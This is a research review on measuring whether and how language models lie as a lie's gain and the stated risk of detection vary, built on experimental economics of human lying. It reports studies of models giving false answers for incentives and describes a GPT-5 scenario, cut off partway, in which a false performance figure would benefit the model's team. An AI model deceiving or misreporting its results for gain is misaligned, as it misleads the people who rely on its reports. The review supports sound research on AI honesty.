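# How language-model lying responds to the size of the gain and the risk of being caught

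## The games, the quantities varied and what counts as a lie

A few of the false statements that language models write look like lies, because the prompt contains the right answer but the model gives a different one that brings an advantage described in the prompt. To find out what governs such answers, researchers have borrowed a method that economists developed to study people. They tell the model what it gains from a false statement, how likely somebody is to find out, and what the penalty is. Then they change one of these quantities, called the dose, in steps while holding the others fixed, and count the lies at each step.

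The share of lies can respond to changes in the gain or the risk in two ways. In a graded response, it passes through intermediate values, so that somewhat more risk leads to somewhat fewer lies. In a threshold response, it stays near one level and then jumps to another at a particular level of gain or risk, or at a particular wording of the prompt. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to keep models honest by checking their statements more often, because under a threshold response a modest increase in checking may change nothing.

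### The sender-receiver game

In a sender-receiver game one player knows the facts, sends a message about them, and may gain if the other player is misled. The best-known version dates from 2005, when the economist Uri Gneezy, in *Deception*, contrasted the moral view that every lie is a sin with the selfish agent of economic theory. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, a later paper with the same main title, describe his set-up. There are two options, A and B, and only the sender knows what each one pays. The sender tells the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more than B or that B will earn the receiver more than A. The receiver then picks an option and both players collect. In the version with the largest stakes the amounts were these:

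| Option the receiver picks | Sender gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $15 |
| B | $15 | $5 |

The sender lies by recommending B. If the receiver follows the recommendation, the sender gains $10 and the receiver loses $10. Gneezy also ran two versions in which the sender gained only $1, while the receiver lost $1 in one and $10 in the other. He did this to separate the effect of the sender's gain from the effect of concern for the receiver.

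The sender's expected gain from lying can differ from the gain in the table because the receiver can ignore the message. Gneezy's senders expected about 80 percent of receivers to follow it. On that expectation, the lie brings 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = $13 and the truth brings 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = $7, so the lie is worth $6 rather than $10. A sender who expects not to be believed has a reason to mislead by telling the truth. Economists call this sophisticated deception, and a count of false messages misses it. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) describes a variant that avoids these problems by giving the receiver no choice, so that the payments depend only on whether the sender lies. This is usually the better design for an experiment with a language model, because otherwise the result depends partly on a guess about the receiver that nobody has measured.

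Changing the amounts in the table changes the kind of lie. A lie that helps the sender and harms the receiver, like the one above, is a black lie. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguished altruistic white lies, which help the receiver at the sender's expense, from Pareto white lies, which help both. A spiteful lie harms both, and experimenters have rarely studied it. Of the 8,728 decisions Capraro gathered from 65 versions of the game, 4,161 concerned black lies, 2,940 altruistic white lies, 1,627 Pareto white lies and none spiteful lies.

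Someone who refuses to tell a black lie may dislike lying or may not want to hurt the other player, and the game cannot show which. Erat and Gneezy found that a large fraction of people were reluctant to tell even a Pareto white lie, which hurts no one, and they took this as evidence of an aversion to lying itself. Likewise, until a model has been offered a lie that hurts no one, its refusal to lie for money could reflect training against harm as easily as training for honesty.

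### The reporting game

In a reporting game, a person observes a result in private, reports it, and collects a payment that depends on the report. There is no second player to persuade. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) gave students in Zurich a die and asked them to report the first number they rolled. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing.

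| Number on the die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for reporting it (francs) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Extra payment for reporting a 5 when this number came up | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A lie here is a report of any number other than the first one rolled. To hide individual lies, the experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to keep rolling after the first throw, so the die left on the table might not show the first roll. They could detect lying only in the group's results, not in any one student's report. If 600 people rolled and reported honestly, about 100 would report a 5. If 200 reported a 5, roughly 100 or more must have lied.

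That secrecy is useful with human subjects because it brings the risk of exposure as close to zero as an experimenter can get it. But the experimenter can't identify individual lies, and is the only one they harm. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia (2013) designed a hybrid game in *Measuring lying aversion* to avoid both problems. A computer assigned a number from 1 to 6, and a sender who knew the number reported a number r to a receiver. The sender earned 10 + 2r whatever the receiver did. The receiver earned 10 by following a true report, nothing by following a false one, and 3 by not following. The experimenters knew the assigned number, so they could identify each lie.

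The hybrid suits language models well because one set of rules produces five sizes of gain, so the experimenter doesn't have to reword the prompt to vary the gain. A sender who reports a 6 always earns 22, so the gain from falsely reporting a 6 falls in steps of 2, from 10 when the assigned number is 1 to 2 when it is 5. In the human version, no sender could hide a lie from the experimenters, which may have made people behave better.

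Researchers can see what the model does in all of these designs, so any risk of being caught that it responds to is one the prompt states or implies.

### When a lie pays

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi recount that economists long assumed a person lies whenever the benefit outweighs the risk of punishment. Let G be the gain from an undetected lie, p the probability of detection and F the penalty. The liar keeps G with probability 1 − p and incurs F with probability p, so on this view lying is worthwhile when (1 − p)G − pF is above zero.

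Experiments on people forced one addition. Many participants, according to Kajackaite and Gneezy, in *Incentives and cheating*, compare the incentive with an intrinsic cost of lying and switch to lying once the incentive is higher. Call that lying cost c: what a player would give up to avoid lying even if nobody could ever discover the lie. Lying then pays when

(1 − p)G − pF − c > 0.

Setting the left side to zero and solving for p gives the break-even risk, at which lying and telling the truth are worth the same:

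p* = (G − c) / (G + F).

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 20 and a lying cost of 1, the break-even risk is 9/30, or 0.30. Doubling the penalty to 40 lowers it to 9/50, or 0.18. Doubling the gain to 20 instead raises it to 19/40, or 0.475. If the lying cost is as large as the gain, the lie isn't worthwhile at any detection risk, and stating a higher risk or a harsher penalty should make no difference. At zero risk, lying is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the lying cost (G > c), so an experimenter can estimate that cost by removing all risk and raising the gain until the model starts to lie.

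The rule assumes that the player takes the stated numbers at face value and weighs them by their probabilities, and that c stays fixed while the other quantities change. The last assumption is doubtful even for people. Gneezy's senders lied less often when the same $1 gain cost the receiver $10 instead of $1, and Battigalli and colleagues conclude that a fixed lying cost alone cannot explain this. With a language model, a further difficulty is that G and F are words in a prompt, and usually nobody pays the gain or collects the penalty.

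### From one decision to a lying rate

As it stands the rule gives a yes or a no. To turn it into a rate, let V stand for the left side of the rule and put it through a logistic curve:

lying rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−kV)).

The number k sets the steepness. In the worked example V equals 9 − 30p, which gives the following rates:

| Detection risk p | V | k = 0.3 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
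| 0.1 | 6 | 86% | over 99% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 71% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | −3 | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −6 | 14% | under 1% | 0% |

The two columns differ only in k, but the response is graded at k = 0.3 and practically a threshold at k = 10. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) uses the same curve for the chance that one simulated player copies another's strategy, with a noise term K that is the inverse of k. Players switch at random regardless of payoffs when K is very large, and copy only those who earn more as K approaches zero.

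An experimenter who tests risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 cannot tell k = 1 from k = 10, because both produce nearly all lies at the lowest risk, half at the middle one and almost none at the highest. The lying rate falls from 90 to 10 percent over a risk range of about 4.4 / (k(G + F)), which is 49 percentage points for k = 0.3, 15 points for k = 1 and 1.5 points for k = 10. An experiment can therefore show that a model's lying rate changes abruptly only if the risks it tests are closely spaced. The steepness also depends on the units, since multiplying G, F and c by ten while keeping k fixed makes the curve ten times as steep.

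A sharp jump can still be evidence against the economic account. Under the formula, even the steepest jump must occur at the break-even risk, so doubling the penalty should move it from 0.30 to 0.18. A high k does not explain a jump that stays at 0.30, or one that appears when the experimenter rewords the prompt without changing any numbers.

### What the rate measures in a model

In an experiment on people, a lying rate of 50 percent usually means that half the participants lied, and the participants may differ a great deal from one another. Of the 36 senders whom Gneezy and colleagues followed over 24 rounds, five told the truth every time and five exaggerated every time it paid. For a model, the experimenter sends one system the same prompt many times, in fresh conversations, and the rate is the share of runs that contain a lie. More runs reduce the sampling error, but they don't show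 how a second model or a second wording would behave. At an observed rate of 50 percent, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 15 points with 40 runs and 7 points with 200.

The runs differ because the software picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero it takes the most probable word every time, so repeated runs of a prompt come out the same or nearly so, and the lying rate at each dose must be close to either 0 or 100 percent. An experimenter who works at temperature zero with a single prompt will find a threshold response whatever the model is like. Above zero the effect is milder but still there. If the choice between truth and lie hangs on a single word, dividing the temperature by ten multiplies k by ten. (Where a model writes out pages of reasoning before it answers, no such simple relation holds.)

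A lying rate reported without its temperature is hard to compare with any other, because temperature can change how often a model gives a particular answer. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, though not for lying. They told a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked whether the number was 7, with 200 trials at each setting. It answered yes in 60.5 percent of trials at temperature 1.0, 76.5 percent at 0.7, 86 percent at 0.4 and 89.5 percent at 0.1. For the number 6, the share of yes answers fell from 20 percent at temperature 1.0 to 8.5 percent at 0.1.

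### When a false statement is not a lie

A model is not lying when it states a falsehood because it misread the payoff table, never learned the fact, or produced a plausible answer with no fact behind it, which researchers call confabulation. A lying rate should count only runs in which the model states something that it has been shown to know is false. Experiments go wrong when they fail to show that the model knows this.

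In an informal experiment, a blogger asked ChatGPT to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it to itself. The next message asked for the number, and either offered no money or offered to donate $5 or $50 to charity if the number was even. The blogger ran each version 40 times. ChatGPT always answered 7 when no money was offered and always gave an even number when either sum was offered. When the blogger promised the money to ChatGPT itself, it again gave even numbers, often adding that an AI assistant cannot accept donations.

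The blogger's headline was that ChatGPT always lies for money, with the caveat that this might be confabulation. Confabulation is the more plausible reading. The experiment resembles the "mind game" of *Incentives and cheating*, in which people privately think of a number, but a person has a number in mind before the money comes up. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a system whose replies depend only on the visible conversation cannot both leave more than one secret possible and stay faithful to a single fixed secret. If the conversation so far fits both 7 and 8, the system's next reply has the same probabilities in either case, so there is no fact about which number it had. Hidden reasoning does not solve this in ordinary chat, because standard interfaces discard it between turns.

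The control runs show a strong tendency to answer 7 when asked, but they don't establish that the model had 7 in mind all along. Huang and colleagues tested directly whether models hold a number in mind. If a model has settled on one number from 1 to 10, its rates of answering yes to "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on must add up to one. For 11 of their 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models claimed to have thought of a number and then denied nearly every candidate. One version of GPT-4o came close to one, at 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the near-match looks like luck. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the argument about the visible conversation does not depend on a model's age.

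A variation in the blogger's experiment supports the same conclusion. Before mentioning money, the blogger asked ChatGPT whether the number was greater than six. ChatGPT nearly always answered yes, and once offered money it tended to report 8, which fits both the earlier answer and the offer. In all, 77 of the 80 paid runs still ended in an even number. The offer plainly changed the output, but $5 and $50 both produced the maximum effect, so even as a test of incentives the experiment can't show whether a larger sum has a larger effect.

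The remedy is to make sure there is a truth to misreport. The experimenter can put it in the prompt, as Gneezy and colleagues did for people by assigning the number. If the truth is general knowledge, the experimenter can ask the same question in a separate conversation with nothing at stake, and keep only the questions the model answers correctly. Both methods need a control without any gain, because models also misreport facts by accident. If a model gets the assigned number wrong in 8 percent of runs when nothing depends on it, and in 30 percent when a false report brings a gain, the offer accounts for 22 of the 30 points, and the model would probably have made the other errors anyway.

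## How human lying responds to gain and risk

Economists tested the decision rule on people long before anyone tested it on language models. If people followed the rule, they would lie more often as the gain rose and less often as the detection risk or the penalty rose, and the lying rate of a large group would change gradually. Experiments only partly support these predictions. People lie more for larger gains in sender-receiver games, but the size of the gain usually makes no difference in reporting games. People who face a single stated detection risk respond to the size of the fine but hardly at all to the risk.

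### Larger gains in sender-receiver games

Gneezy's 2005 experiment varied the sender's gain and the receiver's loss separately, with 75 senders in each version.

| Sender's gain from a believed lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

When the receiver stood to lose $10, raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 increased the lying rate from 17 to 52 percent. When the sender stood to gain $1, raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 cut the rate from 36 to 17 percent. When both rose together from $1 to $10, as gain and loss do whenever two players divide a fixed sum, the rate increased only from 36 to 52 percent. An experimenter who varied the stakes in that way would underestimate the effect of the gain, because the growing harm to the receiver discourages lying.

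Zhang, Moisan and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect of the gain in a repeated game, reported in *Truth-Telling in a Sender–Receiver Game*. They analysed 95 pairs of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, over 60 rounds. In each round the receiver chose between a safe card, which always gave the sender 30 points and the receiver 20, and a risky card whose value only the sender knew. Half the time the risky card was worth 36 points to the receiver, which gave the sender a reason to conceal its value. If the receiver acted on a truthful message about such a card, the sender lost 10 points in one condition and 30 in the other.

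In the first round, before anyone had seen how the other player behaved, 6 of 19 senders lied to save 10 points and 15 of 24 lied to save 30. Some senders also sent false messages when the safe card was best for both players and a lie had no obvious use, perhaps because they expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they suggested. This happened with 6 of 27 senders in the low-stakes condition and 5 of 25 in the high-stakes one. After subtracting those rates, the gain accounts for about 9 percentage points of lying at the low stake and about 43 at the high one. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but senders with more at stake continued to lie more often throughout the 60 rounds. Because the experiment tested only two amounts, it can't show whether the rate of lying rises steadily between 10 and 30 points or jumps at some amount in between.

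These results also don't prove that a larger gain makes people more willing to lie. Some senders would not take $10 from a stranger even if they could do so without lying. Hurkens and Kartik, whose argument Zhang and colleagues take up, proposed that once a person prefers the outcome a lie would bring, the size of the gain may no longer affect the decision to lie. On this reading, Gneezy's larger gain increased the number of senders who wanted the selfish outcome, and a fairly constant share of those were prepared to lie for it. The lying rate would rise with the gain under either explanation, so telling them apart requires a control group that chooses between the same two outcomes without sending a message.

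Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that concern for the other player affects lying. Before the game, participants divided points between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more away lied less as senders. In a second experiment, 108 senders played against computer programs that followed their messages 80, 50 or 20 percent of the time. When telling the truth meant giving up a lot, senders lied most to the program that followed their messages most often. This fits the decision rule well, because senders gain nothing from a lie if the other player doesn't act on it.

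Capraro's pooled data from many experiments allow a cruder comparison. Men told black lies, which pay the liar at the other player's expense, 64 percent of the time, and women 56 percent. When the lie paid both players, the rates were 74 and 71 percent, and when it cost the liar money, they fell to 24 and 17 percent. Most people therefore did not lie when it would lose them money, and a substantial minority told the truth even when a lie would have paid them. The rates come from different experiments with different amounts of money, so we can't tell from them how lying changes as the gain grows.

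### Larger gains in reporting games

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled all the payments in one version of their die game, so that reporting a 5 earned 15 francs instead of 5 francs. The share of liars did not change significantly. Kajackaite and Gneezy list several other experiments in which higher payments did not increase lying. In one, Mazar and colleagues (2008) paid people for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, and found some exaggeration at 10 and 50 cents a puzzle but none at $2.50 or $5.

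Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond pooled studies of lying (90 studies with more than 44,000 people in the published version, 2019) and found that the average report barely rose when the stakes grew 500-fold, although Kajackaite and Gneezy point out that this finding rests largely on their own data. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) combined 565 experiments and found that larger stakes increased dishonesty in games with a second player to persuade but not in games without one.

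To find out why, Kajackaite and Gneezy recruited 1,200 people at a university laboratory in San Diego and split them into 16 groups of 75. In the die game, each person rolled a die in private and won a prize for reporting a 5. In the mind game, each person thought of a number from 1 to 6, then rolled the die, and won the prize for reporting that the two matched. A hidden camera could expose a liar in the die game, but nobody could check what number a person had thought of in the mind game. Each person was offered a single prize of $1, $5, $20 or $50.

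Each game also had a variant. Some people played the die game after 15 minutes of tedious typing for no pay, in case a grievance made them cheat more. Some played the mind game with a second person, who received the prize if they reported no match. An honest group would claim the prize 16.7 percent of the time in all four versions. The actual figures were these:

| Prize | Die game | Die game after unpaid typing | Mind game | Mind game with a second person |
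|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 32% | 32% | 28% |
| $5 | 29% | 32% | 47% | 29% |
| $20 | 33% | 32% | 41% | 49% |
| $50 | 23% | 29% | 49% | 49% |

These rates of claiming the prize include people who really won it. If L is the share of losers who lie, the share of people claiming the prize is R = 1/6 + (5/6)L, so L = (R − 1/6) / (5/6). Averaging the two versions of each game and applying this formula gives estimated lying rates of 14, 17, 19 and 11 percent in the die game as the prize rises from $1 to $50, and 16, 26, 34 and 39 percent in the mind game. The size of the prize had no significant effect in the die game and a highly significant one in the mind game.

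Averaged across the two versions of the mind game, the share of people claiming the prize rose gradually with its size, but the separate versions show less regular patterns. In the version with a second person, the share stayed at 28 or 29 percent up to $5 and was 49 percent at $20. This 20-point jump is statistically significant and may reflect a threshold that the average obscures, although a steep, steady rise between $5 and $20 would have given the same figures. In the version without a second person, the share rose right away as the prize grew, then dipped by 6 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

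Even the clear result is modest. Making the prize 50 times as large raised the estimated lying rate by 23 percentage points. At $50, about six in ten of the people who could have gained by lying told the truth, even though they could not have been caught.

### Why possible exposure weakens the effect of the gain

Kajackaite and Gneezy explain the difference between the games by a fear of exposure that grows with the prize. In the notation of the decision rule, their player lies when

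G − c − γf(G, p) > 0.

Here f is the fear of being caught, which depends on the gain G and on the player's own estimate p of the detection risk, and γ is how much that fear matters to the player. The crucial assumption is that fear grows faster than the gain does. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone has a lying cost of $3, and that fear in the die game subtracts 2 percent of the square of the prize:

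| Prize | Fear in the die game | Value of lying in the die game | Value of lying in the mind game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.02 | −$2.02 | −$2 |
| $5 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2 |
| $20 | $8 | $9 | $17 |
| $50 | $50 | −$3 | $47 |

This person lies in the die game for $5 and $20 but not for $50, and lies in the mind game for any amount from $5 up. A group of such people who differ in how much they fear being caught and how much they dislike lying could easily show no overall trend in the die game.

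The simple rule from the previous section cannot explain this reversal, because if the detection risk and the penalty stay fixed, a larger gain can only make lying more attractive. Participants must have assumed that a larger prize brought closer scrutiny or worse consequences, though nobody had told them so. This is plausible, since students are used to earning a few dollars in lab experiments, and $50 for one roll of a die might well make them wonder whether someone was checking.

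In a sender-receiver game, however, the experimenter can see every lie, and larger gains still produce more lies. Kajackaite and Gneezy argue that the rules of that game include the false message as one of the choices, so a sender has little reason to expect trouble for choosing it. In a die game, players are told to report the result, without any mention of lying. On this account, the deterrent is the player's expectation of suffering for the lie, and being visible is only one reason to expect that.

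*Preferences for Truthfulness* (Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, 2013) reports a game in which each participant acted as a chief executive announcing a company's earnings. The instructions made clear that a false announcement was legal. A false report always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while a true one paid one of five amounts, from 1.5 francs down to 0.3. As the payment for a true report fell, the lying rate rose from 18 to 79 percent. This is a far stronger response than in any die game, even though lying gained a participant at most 1.2 francs. The permission to lie may explain the difference, but participants also decided at all five payment levels and could compare them, which may have drawn their attention to the money.

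Other evidence counts against the fear account, or at least shows that it is incomplete. In a 2014 telephone experiment that Kajackaite and Gneezy discuss, members of the German public tossed a coin at home and reported the result for money. Nobody else could know how the coin had landed, yet there was very little cheating. The German households and the students in San Diego differed in too many ways to tell why their results differed. Kajackaite and Gneezy also did not measure fear directly, but inferred it from the difference between the games. They concede that people may also find it easier to deceive themselves about a number they only thought of. Self-deception could explain why people lied more in the mind game, though it is hard to see why it should increase with the prize.

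### Fines and detection risk

In all the experiments described so far, participants had to guess how likely they were to be caught. Other experiments have stated the risk outright. Laske's *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* describes a large set of these, run jointly with Saccardo and Gneezy on Mechanical Turk. A sender saw the result of a ten-sided die roll and told a receiver which number had come up. The receiver, who knew nothing about the payments, then picked a number. A correct pick earned the sender $5 and the receiver $15, and a wrong pick reversed these amounts. The sender also received a $10 fee for taking part.

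Senders knew that the experimenters would audit some of the messages. The chance of an audit was 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent, and a sender caught lying lost either half of the $25 or all of it. Each sender made one decision under one combination of risk and fine. About 150 senders played under each of the eight combinations, and 151 more played without audits.

The decision rule makes a definite prediction here. Suppose the receiver picks whatever number the message names. An honest sender then leaves with $15 and a successful liar with $25, so the gain is $10. A liar who is fined leaves with $12.50 or with nothing, which is $2.50 or $15 less than honesty would have brought. On average, then, and before any lying cost, lying is worth this much more than telling the truth:

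| Audit risk | Fine of $12.50 | Fine of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.38 | $8.75 |
| 10% | $8.75 | $7.50 |
| 25% | $6.88 | $3.75 |
| 50% | $3.75 | −$2.50 |

Someone with no aversion to lying would break even at an audit risk of 80 percent under the smaller fine and 40 percent under the larger, so they should lie in every case except the last. People with stronger aversions would stop lying sooner as the advantage shrank, so the lying rate should fall markedly from the top of each column to the bottom. At an audit risk of 5 percent, the choice of fine changes the value of a lie by only 63 cents and should make little difference.

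Laske reports that senders responded to the size of the fine but not to the risk of being caught. About 300 senders faced each level of risk, so a true difference of about 12 points between any two levels would probably have shown up. Gamliel and Peer reached the same conclusion about risk in their 2013 paper, *Explicit risk of getting caught does not affect unethical behavior*.

Senders did respond to the audit risk in two follow-ups. In one, 191 senders stated what they would do at each of the four audit risks, knowing that one of their answers would count. In the other, senders played many rounds at a single audit risk and learned after every round whether they had been audited. They ignored the risk in the first round, like the senders in the main experiment, but over time those who faced frequent audits lied less. Laske suggests that people can judge a loss of $25 by itself, but can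 judge a 10 percent risk only when they compare it with another risk, such as 50 percent, or have some experience of how often audits happen.

This would also explain why earlier laboratory studies, many of them about tax evasion, found that detection risk did matter. Most had participants compare several risks or decide repeatedly with feedback. Outside the laboratory, research on crime has generally found that more police reduce it, while harsher sentences have a smaller effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because police numbers are a poor measure of how likely offenders think they are to be caught, and governments do not change those numbers at random. Still, people who live in a place have some experience of how often offenders get caught there.

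A smaller experiment compared the effects of the two parts of an expected penalty, its size and its probability. In *Would I lie to you?* (Cardak, Neelim and colleagues, 2017), 80 people in Melbourne acted as advisers. They knew whether a situation was good or bad and could profit by calling a bad one good. A penalty applied only if the client believed the lie. Payoffs were in points, and five points were worth one Australian dollar.

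| Penalty for a believed lie | Chance that it applied | Expected penalty | Advisers who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 59% |
| 5 points | 100% | 5 points | 50% |
| 50 points | 10% | 5 points | 29% |
| 50 points | 50% | 25 points | 24% |

A 5-point penalty and a 10 percent chance of a 50-point penalty took the same number of points from a liar on average, but the large, unlikely penalty deterred many more people. Advisers earned 50 points more from a believed lie than from a disbelieved one, and 10 points more from the truth than from a disbelieved lie. Without a penalty, they expected 52 percent of clients to believe them, so lying was worth 0.52 × 50 − 10 = 16 points more than honesty. With a 10 percent chance of the 50-point penalty, the average loss of 5 points reduced the gain from a believed lie to 45. Advisers then expected 55 percent of clients to believe them, so lying was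 worth 0.55 × 45 − 10 = 14.75 points more than honesty. The lying rate fell by half even though this advantage had shrunk by only about 25 Australian cents.

A risk-averse person might overreact to a rare large loss, but should also object when its chance rises from 10 to 50 percent. The advisers apparently didn't, but the sample is too small to be sure. Only 42 advisers faced the 10 percent risk and 38 the 50 percent risk, so the 5-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 19 points. The main evidence that detection risk has little effect on a single decision comes from Laske's much larger groups.

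The idea of a penalty, apart from the money, helped deter people from lying. In a second experiment with 66 new participants, Cardak and colleagues reduced the earnings from a believed lie by 5 or 25 points but never called the reduction a penalty. Comparing the two experiments, they attribute up to two-thirds of the large penalties' effect to the psychological burden of breaking a norm that the word "penalty" had brought to mind. Small penalties had no such extra effect.

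A small penalty can even increase the behaviour it punishes. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) studied day-care centres in Israel where a teacher had to stay on when parents collected their children late. For four weeks they only counted the late parents, and for the next twelve the centres charged a fine. More parents came late after the fine was introduced, and the number did not fall when the centres abolished it. The usual explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher, and the fine let them think they were paying for a service. On this explanation, introducing F lowered c in the decision rule.

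The day-care study shows that a person's reluctance to do wrong can change when somebody puts a price on the wrong. However, the study measured lateness rather than lying, and the small certain penalty in Melbourne did not increase deception.

Precise information about a penalty may also deter lying less than vague information. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* (2020) compared telling people the exact distribution of possible fines for lying with telling them only the smallest or the largest fine. People lied less when they were told only one fine, and least when it was the smallest. If people decided whether to lie by calculating expected value, they would need the full distribution, so withholding it should not reliably reduce lying.

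Being caught seems to do little to deter further lies when there is no penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' card game, a receiver who picked the risky card could see whether the sender had lied. Senders were no more truthful after such a discovery than after a lie that went unnoticed. Only 16 pairs had enough discovered lies for this analysis, and a discovered liar lost nothing except possibly the receiver's trust.

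### How personal prices add up to a smooth curve

A group's lying rate may rise smoothly with the gain even if no individual's does. Suppose some people always lie when they gain from it, others never lie, and the rest each have a threshold, which is the gain at which they switch abruptly from truth to lies. Under the decision rule without risk, that threshold is the person's lying cost. The group's lying rate at a given gain is then the share of people who always lie plus the share whose threshold is below that gain. In a large group with varied thresholds, this rate rises smoothly because people switch at different gains.

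The mind-game estimates can be read in this way. About 16 percent of people would have a price of $1 or less, another 10 percent a price between $1 and $5, 8 percent between $5 and $20, and 5 percent between $20 and $50. The remaining 61 percent would want more than $50 or would refuse at any price. But the same estimates fit a group in which everyone is alike and each person's chance of lying climbs from 16 to 39 percent. Kajackaite and Gneezy favour prices, but their participants each made one decision for one prize, and a single decision cannot reveal a price. (When they asked a seminar audience of more than 100, all but one person claimed to have one. That is hard to square with the behaviour of their participants, unless a great many people have prices above $50.)

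An experimenter can separate these possibilities only by following the same person across different gains. Hilbig and Thielmann did so in *Does everyone have a price?* (2017), using repeated die-rolling games with prizes that went above €100. Some people cheated for practically any prize, and others did not cheat even for the largest. A third group cheated more as the prize grew, as the idea of a personal price suggests. A fourth group, like the imaginary player who lies for $20 but not for $50, cheated for small prizes and became more honest as the prizes grew, which no fixed price can explain.

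Opposite responses of this kind can cancel out. If lying rises from 20 to 60 percent in half of a group as the prize grows, and falls from 60 to 20 percent in the other half, the group's rate stays at 40 percent. Individual players in a reporting game may therefore be responding to the stakes even when the group's rate is flat. A smooth rise in the group's rate could likewise come from players who each switch abruptly at a different prize.

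Researchers still disagree about how few types of people are enough to explain lying behavior. Hurkens and Kartik argued that Gneezy's data fit a population with only two types, people who never lie and people who lie whenever they prefer the result. Gibson and colleagues reject a division into purely ethical and purely economic types, because many of their participants lied at some payment levels and told the truth at others. The senders in the hybrid game of Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia also fit the two-type model poorly, since only ten of the 36 were completely consistent.

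### Human patterns a model could match

People respond differently in different experimental designs, so a claim that a model lies as people do has to name the design. In a sender-receiver game that lists the false message among the choices, a human-like model would lie more as its own gain grew and less as the receiver's loss grew. If its lying rate rose with its own gain but did not change with the receiver's loss, the model would be closer to the selfish agent of economic theory than to Gneezy's senders.

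Results from a reporting game are harder to interpret. When exposure seems possible, people lie at the same rate as the payoff rises from $1 to $50, so a flat rate in a model does not by itself show that the model is indifferent to payoffs. A more informative test uses a prompt that rules out exposure and checks whether the lying rate rises by roughly 20 points.

Tests of how models respond to detection risk usually present one risk, one penalty and one decision in each conversation, which comes closest to Laske's main experiment. People in that position respond to the penalty and overlook the risk. If a model's lying rate fell steadily as the stated risk rose from 5 to 50 percent in separate conversations, the model would be following the decision rule more closely than people do. Comparing a model with people who weighed several risks would require putting all the risks into one prompt,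 and comparing it with people who learned from audits would require running many rounds within one conversation.

A model's lying can also be compared with either one person's or a population's. A person with a fixed threshold switches abruptly to lying when the gain passes it, so only a population of such people with different thresholds produces a gradual rise. If one model's lying rate rises smoothly with the gain over hundreds of runs, it matches the population's curve, and it remains a question, as it does for people, whether that curve is an average of many separate switches.

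## The view that models weigh gain against risk by degree

On one view, a language model's lying rate rises steadily with the gain and falls steadily with the risk of being caught, as the decision rule predicts for a large group of people. The best evidence is one informal experiment, in which the lying rate passed through several intermediate values as the stakes grew. Other studies show that many models lie more when a lie is useful, but most of them compare only two or three situations, and higher stakes don't always increase lying. Almost all of this evidence concerns the gain rather than the risk.

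### Why training might produce a graded response

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing. The people in that writing, like the senders in Gneezy's experiment, presumably lie more often when they have more to gain, so accurate predictions of their words have to depend on the stakes. Even if each person lied only when the gain reached a fixed amount, the model could learn to lie more often as the gain grows, as the group does. If 30 percent of people in a certain kind of story would lie to save $1 million and 60 percent would lie to save $3 million, a model that picks its words at random to match those proportions will lie in about 30 percent of runs with $1 million at stake and about 60 percent with $3 million.

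Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks. If a false statement sometimes earns a larger reward and sometimes ruins the task, a model that lies only when the gain is large enough will collect more reward than one that always lies or never does. In *Four Bridges*, a study of deception among AI agents playing a game, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) similarly speculate that human text teaches models how deception works, and that reward-based training may then encourage it where it increases reward.

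The two parts of the argument lead to different predictions. A model that imitates people should share their biases, such as a tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, whereas one that has learned just to maximise its payoff should respond only to the difference between the outcomes.

Direct evidence that reward increases deception is weak. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a deception rate of 51 percent for a model that had an incentive to deceive. Further training towards business goals raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This training was short and mild compared with what developers do before they release a model, so the result neither supports nor refutes the argument.

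### An experiment with thirteen budgets

In 2026 a researcher varied the stakes of a lie in small, even steps and reported the results in an unreviewed blog post. The model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5, played the strategic analysis lead for a firm's domestic projects in the United States. Its team competed for money with the firm's international projects team, and each had a budget of $3 million. The model's standing instructions also gave it the long-term goal of putting U.S. interests first.

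The model had to write a self-evaluation that included a performance figure for its team. Private data in the prompt gave the true figure as 71.3 percent. The model could infer from other material that the firm would decide in its team's favour only if the figure was 90 percent or more. An honest report therefore always led to the worse outcome, and a lie had to add at least 18.7 percentage points to succeed.

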